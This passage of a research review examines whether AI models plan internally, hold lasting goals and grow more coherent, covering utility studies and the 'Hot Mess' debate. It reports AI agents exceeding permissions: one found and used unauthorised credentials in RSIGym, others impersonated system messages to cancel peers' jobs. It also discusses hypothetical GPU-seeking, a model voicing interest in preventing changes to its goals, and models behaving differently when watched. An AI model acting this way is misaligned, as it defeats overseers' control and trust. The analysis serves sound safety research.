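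The interventions were the weakest part of the study. The researchers replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the model or the goal stood elsewhere. Replacing them in any one of the three layers tested never changed the chosen move in 456 runs, although replacing them in every layer always did. The researchers could therefore read a rough map and plan from the activations, but couldn't show that the model used those particular representations. They conclude that its internal states are "consistent with an interpretation of the agent as goal-directed", and leave the causal question open.

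The model also did badly in grids where squares were hidden until they came into view, even though they stayed visible afterwards. It retraced its steps and headed for known dead ends, as did GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model at the time. OpenAI has since released far more capable models, but the failures show that competence at many other tasks hadn't given either model a general ability to search a maze.

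### A proof that reward can teach search

Hubinger and colleagues worried that gradient descent might not be able to reach a search procedure in small steps. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, prove that it can in one simple case.

Their agent explores a hidden tree in which every junction has k branches and one endpoint is the goal. It sees only the name of its current node and whether that node is a junction, a dead end or the goal. It can go down a branch or back up. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, and an episode ends early if it repeats a move at the same node.

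The network chooses by adding two sets of scores. One component looks up which branches the agent has already tried at this node and lowers their scores. The other raises the score for going up at a dead end and lowers it at a junction. Once the agent has tried every branch at a junction, their scores are all so low that going up has the highest score. Together these rules produce depth-first search, which explores one branch to its end before backing up to try the next.

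Training begins with trees one level deep. After this stage the agent has almost mastered them, but it doesn't reliably go back up from a junction after trying all its branches. Its success rate on trees with l levels is therefore at most of the order of 1/kˡ⁻¹, where k is the number of branches at each junction. With three branches and four levels, that is about one in 27. Training then moves to trees with two levels, where the agent learns to go back up reliably. For any small ε and any depth limit chosen in advance, the agent then succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε on trees up to that depth. The bound on the training time grows as k to the power of the depth limit, so with three branches each extra level triples it.

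If the goal is more likely to be in some branches than others and the reward shrinks with time, the best policy tries the likelier branches first. In simulations with three branches, training produced this order, and the results generally agreed with the theory.

The proof depends on a set-up that makes search much easier to learn. Yang and colleagues fix most of the network's possible connections at zero, leaving those that the search needs. They give every node, action and label its own cleanly separated code, choose the order of the lessons, and train only one part of the network in the second stage. The theorem therefore shows that training can reach a search procedure in a network whose design already suits the task, but not how often an ordinary network would learn to search.

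The agent also searches by moving through its environment, without holding alternative plans in advance. In the weights that Yang and colleagues construct, the label marking the goal has no effect on the policy, because the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal. The network reliably reaches the goal without representing it, which is a difficulty for anyone who expects to find a network's goal by first locating its search.

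### A world model without a goal

Richens and colleagues proved a more general result in 2025, in *General agents contain world models*. They showed that if an agent can achieve a wide range of multi-step goals nearly as reliably as possible, an outsider can recover an approximate model of the environment from the agent's choices. The model must be more accurate if the agent fails less often or handles longer goals. An agent that is good only at goals for the next step needn't contain such a model.

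The recovery works by offering the agent choices between goals. Suppose a door opens on 70% of attempts. We tell a courier to achieve either of two goals, getting through on at least r of the next ten attempts or getting through on fewer than r, and its first move shows which it has chosen. The first goal has a 65% chance of success if r is 7, but only a 38% chance if r is 8. A competent courier therefore switches to the second goal when r rises from 7 to 8, from which we can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time. More attempts would give a finer estimate.

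The theorem doesn't require the agent to plan with this model, or even to store it in a recognisable form. The courier in the earlier example only looks up moves in a table, which gives the first move between any two of 100 rooms. Yet anyone could reconstruct the whole map from that table, because two rooms share a door exactly when the first move from one to the other is to go straight there.

The model also doesn't supply a goal; in the theorem, goals come from outside. A courier that wants to get through the door and one that wants to stay out can use the same knowledge of it. The result strengthens the case that a generally competent policy knows what its actions do, which is one part of consequentialist reasoning. The policy would also need a way to rank outcomes, and would have to keep the same ranking when nobody has set it a task.

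### How far the plans reach, and whose goals they serve

The Sokoban network is both the clearest planner and the most specialised, and it plans dozens of moves ahead. The chess network looks ahead only to its own next move after the opponent's reply. Claude 3.5 Haiku planned to the end of a line of verse, and GPT-OSS-20B represented its next step fairly well and the following few only faintly. Longer plans may exist in the text that newer models write, or in activations that nobody has decoded. These findings show that some trained networks plan internally, but they fall far short of showing that every competent network does.

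None of these studies locates a goal that persists from one task to another. The Sokoban targets and the maze's goal square are part of the input, and the rules of chess define winning. To find a persisting goal, researchers would need to identify a representation that stays the same when the task changes, and show that altering it changes which outcome the network pursues. Anthropic's experiment on the grader representation in Claude Fable 5 is a step in that direction. But it concerned training, where there is always a grader, so it doesn't show whether the representation reflects a lasting desire for approval or a skill that training episodes require.

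## Whether goal pursuit learned in one setting spreads to others

Nobody has found a goal in the Sokoban network that extends beyond the current board, and a far more capable policy might also have no goals beyond its current task. It could plan a months-long research project and have no aims once the project ended. Such a policy would be less worrying than one that pursues the same goal across tasks.

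Jeremy Gillen and Matt MacDermott debated whether a policy like this could exist in *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished online dialogue. Gillen is a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and MacDermott led the work on the MEG measure. Gillen had claimed that a highly capable AI will have long-term goals that stay the same when its context changes. MacDermott replied that "goal-directed" can mean two things. A system may have a fixed goal that it works towards everywhere, or it may be able to work towards goals that are context-bound, meaning that its context determines which goal it has at the time, if any.

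Both men accept that hard tasks require some goal pursuit. To complete a six-month research project in machine learning, a system has to set an objective, break it into parts, plan, test its ideas and revise them. They disagree about what happens if the project runs short of GPUs, the chips that train AI models. The system might find GPUs on a server it has no permission to use, look for login details, ask somebody for access or trick them into giving it, and try another method whenever one fails. MacDermott thinks a system could know how to do all this but see no reason to do it.

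Gillen first took MacDermott to mean a planner with a rule against certain strategies. Gillen thinks such a planner could exist and be stable, but that instilling the right rule would be about as hard for developers as instilling the right goal. MacDermott instead meant that a model trained on records of human research might learn to combine people's tactics in new ways. If taking GPUs isn't among those tactics, the model may never consider it, so it wouldn't need a rule against it.

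### From memorised plans to planning on the spot

Gillen's argument has four steps.

1. Programs lie on a spectrum. At one end, a program repeats a stored sequence of actions. At the other, it works backwards from the outcome it wants to the action most likely to produce it, every time it acts. Programs in between store patterns, and the more abstract the patterns, the more situations they fit.
2. Novel research keeps producing obstacles that nobody has met before, which is where stored plans help least. A capable researcher must therefore be well towards the planning end.
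3. One pattern comes up constantly in research: notice that something useful is missing, work out where to get it, and get it. Training on thousands of varied tasks will teach a general version of this pattern.
4. A shortage of GPUs is an ordinary case of something missing, so the system will apply the pattern there too.

The courier with the two-line table is at the memorising end of this spectrum, and the courier with a map is at the planning end. A courier that has learned "if a door is shut, try the next one" is in between. It can handle doors it has never seen, but it won't try a window.

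The crux for Gillen is how unusual the search for GPUs would be. He claims he could find more than ten parts of any genuinely novel six-month project that differ more from the training data than that search does. He concedes that "different" isn't well defined and should reflect what the training algorithm treats as similar, but he expects our intuitions to be close enough. MacDermott had no refutation and said he needed time to think about it.

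A rough calculation shows how much would follow from the crux. Suppose each project has ten such parts, equally hard and independent, and the system completes half of its projects. It must then succeed at each part about 93% of the time, because 0.93 to the tenth power is roughly a half. If finding GPUs is less unusual than any of these parts, the system can probably do that too.

But this concerns what the system is able to do, and MacDermott wanted to discuss what it would be inclined to do, which Gillen agreed was the relevant question. Training rewards the system for getting through the ten strange parts because they belong to the project. The unfamiliarity of taking someone else's GPUs doesn't settle whether that belongs to the project too. Human researchers overcome many strange obstacles without breaking into servers. Gillen could reply that people have values that stop them, and that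 developers would have to instil those values on purpose.

### Why MacDermott expects narrower goals

MacDermott doubts that a system has a single position on the spectrum. The same system might choose chess moves by looking ahead but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard, whatever their effect.

MacDermott also distinguishes how much a system knows from how much of that knowledge it uses to pursue goals. Suppose developers take a model with broad knowledge and train it to do machine learning research. It becomes good at pursuing research goals and invents strategies that people don't use. Trainers catch and penalise some bad strategies but miss others. In his story, the model becomes more useful than any human researcher, but it isn't extremely dangerous because it still doesn't search everything it knows for ways to advance its project.

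Gillen accepts this separation for less capable systems but expects it to shrink. He argues that a planner that routinely looks for missing knowledge could use information stored elsewhere in the network, and that thousands of training tasks would reward it for learning to access that information. He admits that the habit of looking could fail in some unusual contexts, but a system that had the habit only in very narrow settings wouldn't be able to produce new research.

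MacDermott also argues that, in the systems he is familiar with, progress in capability seems to come from amortised computation, meaning work done once in training and stored. For example, two chess programs may use the same tree search, but one judges positions with a few hand-written rules and the other with excellent learned estimates. The second plays better and looks more like a consistent maximiser, although it searches no more than the first. A researcher might likewise be very competent because of better stored habits rather than a more general search.

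Gillen replied that he counts any algorithm as consequentialist if it keeps a plan on track despite new obstacles. In his view, if stored habits combine to do that, we should predict the system's behaviour as we would a planner's. He thought language models at the time of OpenAI's o1 mostly lacked this ability, since they often gave the standard answer to a familiar riddle even when someone had changed it to make it easy, but he allowed that written reasoning might give them the ability.

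His definition makes it less important whether the habits are stored, but it doesn't settle how widely they apply. MacDermott raised the "reversal curse" on this point. A language model may be able to name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but unable to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Such a model could more easily plan how to convince Cruise that someone knows his mother than how to convince Pfeiffer that someone knows her son. The facts a planner can use therefore depend on how the network happens to store them.

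Gillen agreed about the facts but not about the procedure for finding them. People who can't remember something often think of related things until they remember it, and this works for almost any kind of knowledge. He expects a research system to have many such procedures and to use them whenever it gets stuck. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) supports the idea that what a model learns in one domain can help it in another, but better performance in a new domain doesn't show that a goal has spread to that domain.

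### A word, a letter and a style of research

MacDermott then used three thought experiments to argue that training can shape a competent planner through things that aren't goals.

In the first case, developers train a capable agent to output only "blah" whenever its prompt contains "blah". MacDermott expects the network to learn a simple condition that bypasses its planning, instead of planning how to output "blah". He was more than 80% confident that this would usually happen.

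Gillen pointed out that other mechanisms would produce the same output. The agent might find "blah" beautiful, believe that it will be punished for saying anything else, or have something like a compulsion. A simple condition isn't necessarily the easiest thing to learn, because the network uses the same weights for every token. The mechanism that training produces depends on which small change to the existing agent would produce the new behaviour.

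He also offered a counterexample, a string of characters that appears countless times in a model's training data, almost always with the same last letter. He suggested that, if MacDermott were right, the model should be unable to write the string with a different ending, even on request. MacDermott answered that the model's usual methods of prediction already give the right ending for that string, so training never pushed it to bypass them. In the "blah" case those methods give the wrong answer, and training penalises the model for relying on them.

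Gillen changed his mind about this case. Since "blah" is a single token, a small change near the network's output might be enough to override everything else. He kept his doubts about behaviour that takes many tokens, including anything as complicated as obtaining GPUs.

The next experiment bans the letter "g" from the model's written reasoning while developers train it on difficult tasks. MacDermott expects the model to use synonyms, or perhaps to replace "g" with another letter. He also expects the ban to have side effects on the model's research, such as making it use a technique called "graph aggregation" less often because of the name. Gillen finds this plausible for problems with many solutions. If a problem has only one solution, Gillen expects the model to find it however many g's it involves, because training would have penalised failure too heavily.

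Finally, developers use GPT-4 to grade how closely the model's ideas resemble the style of the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, and reward both this resemblance and competence. MacDermott thinks this would change which strategies occur to the model, but not the goal by which it judges them, so the model might overlook some effective strategies. Gillen thinks this prediction is too specific about the inside of a future AI, because training might instead change the model's preferences, its memory or hundreds of small biases, each of which would have different effects in new situations.

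If the style is only a habit, Gillen expects the model to outgrow it. After six months of doing research and reading other people's work, the model might notice that it rarely has certain kinds of ideas, and then practise having them. If the style is part of its goal, the model could keep the style even after finding that it makes its research worse.

By the end, Gillen agreed that many things besides goals shape behaviour. The remaining dispute is whether those things still shape behaviour when they get in the way of a goal. This matters for safety because a habit of never considering other people's GPUs is reassuring only if it lasts when the project is stuck. The model that Arghal and colleagues tested kept picking up a useless key, so learned associations can persist when they interfere with a task. But that model was solving small mazes, and it lacked the months of experience that might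 have exposed its mistake.

### A goal for every task, or one goal for all of them

*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay about arguments for AI catastrophe, defends context-bound goals more generally. The essay expects AI systems to have goals, in the sense that assuming a goal helps to predict what they do, and to get round obstacles to achieve them. It argues that this makes only one of the following claims likely:

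- For every task, there is some outcome that the policy pursues.
- There is some outcome that the policy pursues in every task.

An assistant might set reminders so that one person gets to a meeting next Thursday, and later investigate a scientific question for someone else. It pursues an outcome in each task, and the first outcome is days away. It may also apply the same standard to both tasks, such as "do what people ask, helpfully and honestly". But it needn't pursue any single state of the world across both.

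According to the essay, an earlier article by Gillen and a co-author supports only the first of these claims. Training on a wide range of tasks may even make the second less likely to be true. For example, an assistant that wanted more diamonds in the world regardless of its task would tend to do worse at booking meetings.

A commenter objected that context-bound goals can be dangerous too. A typo in a prompt might give one copy of a model the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. If this copy can hack into computers, it can start more copies with the same prompt, and the context could continue indefinitely. It could also build another AI with a fixed goal. Neither case requires the goal to spread to the model's other contexts. Confining a goal to one context therefore provides protection only while people control the contexts.

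### What a system might conclude about its own goals

Gillen also claimed that context-bound goals are unstable under reflection, but the dialogue barely discusses this. The 2025 essay *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* makes a similar case for language-model agents. It describes a hypothetical agent that behaves well, handles long tasks competently, and can remember some of its conclusions.

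The agent breaks a request into smaller tasks. Whenever it completes one, it asks why it was doing that task, which leads it back to the larger one. Once it has finished the request, it will probably hand over the results, but it may sometimes ask why it was following the request. It has no clear answer, because its most basic goals are implicit in its weights and neither the agent nor its developers know exactly what they are. The agent has a reason to investigate, because it is less likely to achieve its goals if it misunderstands them.

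The essay lists many conclusions the agent might reach. It might decide that its goal is to be helpful in the way its developers intended. It might decide that "following instructions" only ever meant continuing from whatever text came before, so it doesn't need people to provide instructions. Or it might find that it has many small goals for different contexts and try to merge them.

The agent might also settle on a fixed ranking of its goals. Open-ended goals compete for time and resources, and an agent that forgets or replaces a goal is unlikely to achieve it. Once the agent realises this, it has a reason to decide which goals matter most and to protect them. Omohundro made a similar argument about machines that rewrite themselves, but this agent would only have to write notes that it will read later.

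Training on long tasks discourages an agent from abandoning what it was asked to do. The essay argues that this pressure fades as such behaviour becomes rare, so training may provide only just enough pressure. Suppose an agent reconsiders its basic goals once in every 10,000 tasks. If its developer runs a million tasks a day, this will happen 100 times daily. If the agent has lasting memory, a single new conclusion could affect everything it does afterwards.

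One commenter objected that reasoning about a goal is different from changing it. We can ask ourselves whether we want to get thirsty, but we can't decide not to. Developers have used an enormous amount of computation to train language models to follow instructions, so the models may be just as unable to reason their way out of following them. The essay's author replied that hunger strikers feel hungry and still act on a goal they have adopted. This is a good example of an explicit goal overriding a built-in one, but hunger strikes are rare, and the strikers usually already had strong values.

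*Two Tales of AI Takeover* raises a different difficulty, which is that an agent's other values may make protecting a goal a bad choice, even though doing so usually helps to achieve the goal. Someone who wants money has some reason to rob a badly guarded bank, but most people don't rob one. If an assistant plans a trip only because it values being helpful, it has no reason to resist when the traveller cancels. On reflection, the assistant might then make helpfulness or obedience its central value, which would unify its goals without giving it an outcome to pursue at all costs.

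The 2025 essay accepts that an agent might decide it doesn't need a lasting goal, but doubts that the agent would stick to that decision. A later task could require it to pursue some goal as well as possible, and it might then conclude that it should make that goal permanent.

When an agent reflects, it will see a conflict between its goals in different contexts as a problem only if it already cares about more than its present context. If each of its standards applies in only one context, it could reach one conclusion about its goals while booking meetings and another while doing research. Lasting memory makes it more likely that one of these conclusions will spread to the other context.

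### Experiments that would separate the two views

If Gillen is right, systems that get better at novel research should also become more inclined to go beyond the resources people gave them, even if they never practised this in training. If MacDermott is right, that inclination should depend on details of the training, and two systems equally good at research could differ greatly in it. A direct test would train two systems to the same level of research ability but give only one of them practice at obtaining resources. Both would then get a project with too few GPUs and some unallotted ones within reach. The test requires control over each system's whole training history, and no one appears to have published such an experiment.

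The closest case comes from *RSIGym* (2026), in which AI agents carry out research on a limited budget. In one run, Claude Opus 5 listed the settings available to its programs and found login credentials for the service that ran the agent itself, which the project's budget didn't cover. It wrote scripts to check whether using the credentials reduced its balance, and sent requests to about 14 models, although the experiment allowed only one. A monitoring agent reported this, and the researchers stopped the run. By then, 15 requests had succeeded, worth about six cents.

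This looks much like the start of Gillen's route to more GPUs. But it was one run, and Opus 5 may have learned in earlier training to try any credentials it finds. Gillen says we need to know an agent's history before we can tell whether it is planning or repeating old actions.

In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents shared a computing cluster whose software prevented them from touching one another's jobs. Some got around this by sending messages that impersonated the system. One message told its recipient to run a job-cancelling command "immediately to avoid account suspension". No agent tried to reconfigure the cluster. Gillen can cite the fake messages as evidence, and MacDermott can cite the lack of any attempt at reconfiguration, though the agents may not have tried it because they expected it to fail.

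Experiments are easier to control in small systems. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents to pursue one object, or one object and then another, and tries to predict from this history what they will pursue in unfamiliar environments. MacDermott proposed looking inside a network instead. Researchers would train it to carry out a complicated algorithm, then add the "blah" task and check whether the network had modified the algorithm or learned to bypass it.

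To test the effect of reflection, a commenter on the 2025 essay suggested giving a model slightly contradictory goals and seeing whether it settles on one of them over a very long conversation. As of September 2025, the essay's author had found no study that directly tested what happens when models reason about their goals. The author tried having Claude Opus 4.1 do this once, and it could produce many of the essay's arguments but needed a lot of prompting. Its responses also expressed an interest in preventing changes to its goals, though the leading questions may have encouraged this.

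The essay also cites Anthropic's observation that, in automated tests that gave Claude models a task or role, about 13% of conversations drifted within 50 turns into what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state. The models reached the same state from different starting points, which is part of Yudkowsky's test for a consequentialist. But the test also requires a system to overcome obstacles to reach that state, and the drift doesn't show that the models would.

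## Whether models' choices become more consistent as they grow more capable

Premise 2 relies on a pressure that removes inconsistent choices. If the pressure is real, more capable models should choose more consistently. The results of three studies of language models seem to conflict on whether they do. Consistency rose steadily with size in one study and had no clear relation to size in another. In the third, larger models' mistakes were sometimes less consistent than those of smaller models.

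### Turning answers into utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 language models pairs of descriptions drawn from a set of 500. Each described a possible state of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked which state each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also swapped the order of the options, because order can affect the answer.

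A language model may answer the same question differently on different attempts, so no fixed set of utilities will match every answer. The researchers therefore used a random-utility model, which treats an outcome's utility as a number that fluctuates from one attempt to the next. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures the size of the fluctuations. On each attempt, the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. If the fluctuations are independent and follow a bell curve, the probability that it picks x over y is

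P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose every outcome's utility has a variance of 0.5, so the square root of any two outcomes' summed variances is 1. If a language model picks a parrot over an umbrella 84% of the time, the parrot's average utility is 1 higher than the umbrella's, because Φ(1) is 84%. If it picks the umbrella over a pencil 69% of the time, the umbrella's average utility is 0.5 higher than the pencil's, because Φ(0.5) is 69%. The parrot's average utility is then 1.5 higher than the pencil's, so the language model should pick the parrot over the pencil about 93% of the time.

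This prediction is wrong if the language model usually picks the pencil over the parrot, because its preferences then form a cycle and no averages will fit all three results. Mazeika and colleagues fitted averages and variances to each language model's answers, then checked how well these predicted comparisons left out of the fitting.

The predictions became steadily more accurate as models grew. Larger models also had firmer preferences, and the largest produced cycles in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from choosing by coin toss. In more capable models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. This held even when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves, as with the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in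 2028.

These regularities are substantial, but pressure to avoid losses is only one possible cause. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' utilities resembled one another more, and suggested that this was because their training data overlapped. A model that predicts text better may also imitate the opinions in it more consistently.

Their results on money support this explanation. As models grew, their choices between $1,000 now and a different sum later fitted a hyperbolic curve better and an exponential curve worse. People's choices also tend to fit a hyperbolic curve. Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent's preferences reverse as time passes. For example, an agent that divides any sum by 1 + 0.2 × the number of months it has to wait prefers $1,000 today to $1,150 in a month, which it values at only $958. But it prefers $1,150 in 13 months (worth $319) to $1,000 in 12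 months (worth $294). If it still discounts the same way a year later, it will prefer the $1,000. Larger models therefore moved closer to a human pattern of choice that pressure to be coherent should remove.

Because the questions only allow the answers "A" or "B", a model can't express the incomplete preferences that Thornley describes, and the method can't distinguish them from indifference. A model that always answers "A" also looks indifferent, because it picks each outcome half the time once the order is swapped. Some of the apparent growth in firm preferences may therefore come from larger models being less sensitive to order.

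### Improving one option step by step

A utility function that fits a fixed list of outcomes may not extend sensibly to new ones. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested this with variations on some of the same outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

The researchers built 100 "ladders" of seven statements each, with the original outcome in the middle, three worse versions below it and three better ones above. A ladder for an outcome involving a generator, for instance, might run from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the ladders, people revised some of them, and GPT-5.5 checked the order of the steps. The researchers then compared every step with 30 fixed statements, asking each question 20 times.

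Each pairing of a ladder with a fixed statement produces a curve of seven win rates, so each model has 3,000 curves. A curve passes the main test if it never falls as the outcome improves. The researchers tested 16 configurations, counting a model with its written reasoning on and off as two. The table shows the share of curves that passed for the six models they tested both ways.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
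|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Size didn't predict consistency within the GPT-5.4 family, where the mid-sized model was the most consistent with or without reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with no reasoning mode, scored 60.0%, slightly above the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models on larger ones' outputs may itself increase their consistency, which would make the effect of size hard to isolate.

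Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models a lot, and helped the smallest most. It made little difference to Nemotron and Opus, and GLM did worse with it. The evidence that reasoning helps more than size therefore comes mainly from one family of models.

In direct comparisons between two steps from the same ladder, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average, yet only 59.5% of the curves passed. So a model may prefer an improved outcome to the original and the original to a fixed statement, but prefer the fixed statement to the improved outcome. Mazeika and colleagues had found such preference cycles to be very rare in large models.

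Much of this conflict comes from the two studies' counting methods. A curve fails if it falls at any of its six steps. If each step had an independent 8% chance of a fall, about 61% of curves would pass, which is close to the average. The cycles are also easier to find on a ladder, because neighbouring steps are close together in utility. Three outcomes chosen at random from 500 are usually far apart, so small fluctuations rarely change their order.

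The random-utility model treats such fluctuations as noise, while the ladder test treats them as failures. For example, the version of GLM-4.5 that had only been through pretraining followed the ladders closely, but with many small reversals. Only 10.1% of its curves passed the test, yet curves without reversals accounted for 96% of the variation in its win rates, one of the highest figures in the study.

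The test can also be too lenient. If a model picks the fixed statement every time, however good the alternative gets, its curve is flat and passes. Opus 4.6 scored highest, but its curves were notably flat, and it had the smallest share of curves with a statistically reliable trend both with reasoning (58.0%) and without (63.5%). Its preferences may be firm rather than sensitive to the improvements. Such preferences could be coherent, since a better generator may still matter less than somebody's life.

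Ajayi and colleagues found the most reversals on topics where people disagree, such as religion and personal freedom, and the fewest in statements about life and species. They suggest that the models reproduce contradictions in their training data. This is plausible, but the study had only one ladder on religion and three on personal freedom. The researchers also acknowledge that models may be unable to tell some neighbouring steps apart.

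Their study is strong evidence that a fitted utility function does not reliably predict every new choice, but weaker evidence that models have no stable preferences. On average, in about 95% of ladders, a step's position helped predict choices that the researchers had held back.

### The hot mess hypothesis

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that systems become less coherent as they become more capable. He called this the "hot mess theory of intelligence", after the inconsistent and self-defeating behaviour of people, who seem to be the most intelligent animals. If the theory is right, a superintelligent system is less likely to pursue a wrong goal relentlessly.

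He tested it by asking colleagues with backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning to rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Five ranked them by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Within each category, the more intelligent entries tended to rank as less coherent.

The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein called the results suggestive rather than definitive, and pointed out that people may mistake behaviour they don't understand for incoherence. A crow, for example, might be as coherent as a sea anemone but do more things that puzzle us.

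He also recognised that a less coherent system could still be more effective. A system with 100 units of ability that directed only 30% of them at its aims would apply 30 units to those aims, while one with 10 units that directed 80% would apply eight. Jakub's *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* therefore argues that it is more useful to ask how much influence a system has on its environment. A commenter on a later critique gave the example of Google, which is probably less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees, but far more capable.

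### Whether mistakes repeat

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, published in January 2026, Sohl-Dickstein and others replaced the survey with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times and split their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. "Incoherence" ("error-incoherence" in the revised paper) is variance divided by total error.

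Suppose a robot has to put parcels on a mark, and they land 0.3 metres to the left on average, scattering by about 0.1 metres around that point. Bias squared is 0.09 and variance is 0.01, so variance makes up 10% of the total error of 0.10. A second robot's parcels land only 0.1 metres off on average but scatter by about 0.17 metres. Its bias squared is 0.01 and its variance is 0.03, so variance makes up 75% of the total error of 0.04. The second robot is more accurate, but its errors vary more.

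Variance's share of total error can rise even when variance falls. If engineers improve the first robot until bias squared and variance are both 0.005, its total error drops from 0.10 to 0.01 and its variance halves, but variance's share rises from 10% to 50%.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. They adapted the formula to each task and usually collected at least 30 attempts per question.

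When models reasoned for longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of their error. Longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Variance still made up a larger share of the error in attempts with more reasoning than the median, although these were about as accurate as the rest. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered variance's share for all of them except Sonnet 4, which fits Ajayi and colleagues' finding that turning reasoning on usually helps. These results are compatible with the result for longer attempts, because allowing a model more reasoning is different from selecting the attempts in which it happened to reason for a long time.

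Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, were more accurate. On easy general-knowledge questions, the share of error due to variance fell as the models grew. On the hardest questions, it stayed the same or rose, though the rise was noisy. In a summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the overall relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent.

The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to copy an algorithm that descends step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers infer that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. The experiment is a direct attempt to study how a learned optimiser might fail, but it covers only a simple case in which the researchers chose the objective.

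Averaging several attempts reduces variance without changing bias. For the robot whose error was 75% variance, averaging three attempts would cut variance from 0.03 to 0.01 and its share of the error to 50%. The researchers averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions and saw the expected fall. An agent acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

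### Objections to the measure

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper's measure doesn't match what people usually mean by incoherence. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent, while an excellent model with very little variance but even less bias would count as very incoherent. A commenter adds that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random, which could be wrongly counted as incoherence. A co-author of the "Hot Mess" paper conceded that the term had caused confusion and offered "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

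Sohl-Dickstein admitted that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy but defended the paper. He considers the relationship with model size complex and the relationship with task length extremely robust. Developers work hard to reduce total error, he says, but make no meaningful effort to change how it divides into bias and variance. If a very capable model's remaining errors are mostly variance, its unintended behaviour is less likely to form a single plan across many copies or over a long time. He makes an exception for bad goals that developers have trained into a model directly.

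This reply is reasonable for errors that appear in testing. RobertM is more worried about a model that behaves well while people measure it and pursues another goal later. Sohl-Dickstein says such a model would have high bias because it would consistently bring about the wrong outcome. But its bias would be high only in situations where it acts on its hidden goal, and an ordinary benchmark may contain none of these.

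A commenter defended the study on other grounds. If training produces a powerful general planner before it settles what the planner aims at, the planner's failures should be competent and repetitive, like those of the CoinRun agent that ran right and missed the coin. Finding mostly scattered failures is evidence against this account of training. The evidence is weaker if the failures don't come from the model's aims, and many failures on science questions are just mistakes.

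The result on reasoning length also has other possible explanations. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more answers to a question look plausible than a short one can. Answers would then vary more after long reasoning because of the question, regardless of the model. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes that a model may lose track of earlier instructions, fail to look for information it needs, or have the wrong values. It suggests repeating important instructions just before a decision to see which failures disappear. If most do, the models had suitable aims but lost track of them.

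### Preferences that nobody has to act on

None of the three studies establishes that a model pursues a goal. Mazeika and colleagues come closest. They asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. They also described 20 situations in which one state could lead to another. Larger models' valuations of the earlier states were more consistent with treating them as means to the later ones, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities of one state leading to the other unrealistic.

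Valuing things as means to an end is part of consequentialist reasoning, but the models only had to state preferences. A film critic can have consistent preferences among 500 films without trying to get any of them made. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, but Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

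*The Hot Mess of AI* included software tasks that required actions, but it measured error against a target the researchers chose. A policy can fail consistently because it has the wrong goal or because it has no goal. For example, the courier with the two-line table always gets stuck at the same shut door, so its error is all bias and it counts as perfectly coherent by this measure.

These studies also test the pressure towards coherence only indirectly, because contradictory answers to separate questions have no consequences for a model. The answers are therefore weak evidence about the pressure, whether they are consistent or not. Failed software repairs can have consequences, but the pressure should reduce the total amount of self-defeating behaviour, and that total could fall even as variance makes up a larger share of the remaining error.

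The models tested are no longer the most capable, either. Hägele and colleagues used the leading models of summer 2025, and the newest that Ajayi and colleagues tested were GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. The ladder study partly replicates *Utility Engineering* on newer models, but it also uses a different measure, so it can't show whether the original trend has continued.

Researchers could test this more directly by giving models of different sizes the same budget to manage over a long task, with offers that would lose an inconsistent agent money. They could measure how much each model lost by its own stated standards, then block its usual way of reaching its stated goal and see whether it found another.

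## What safety difference remains if the policy is an optimiser

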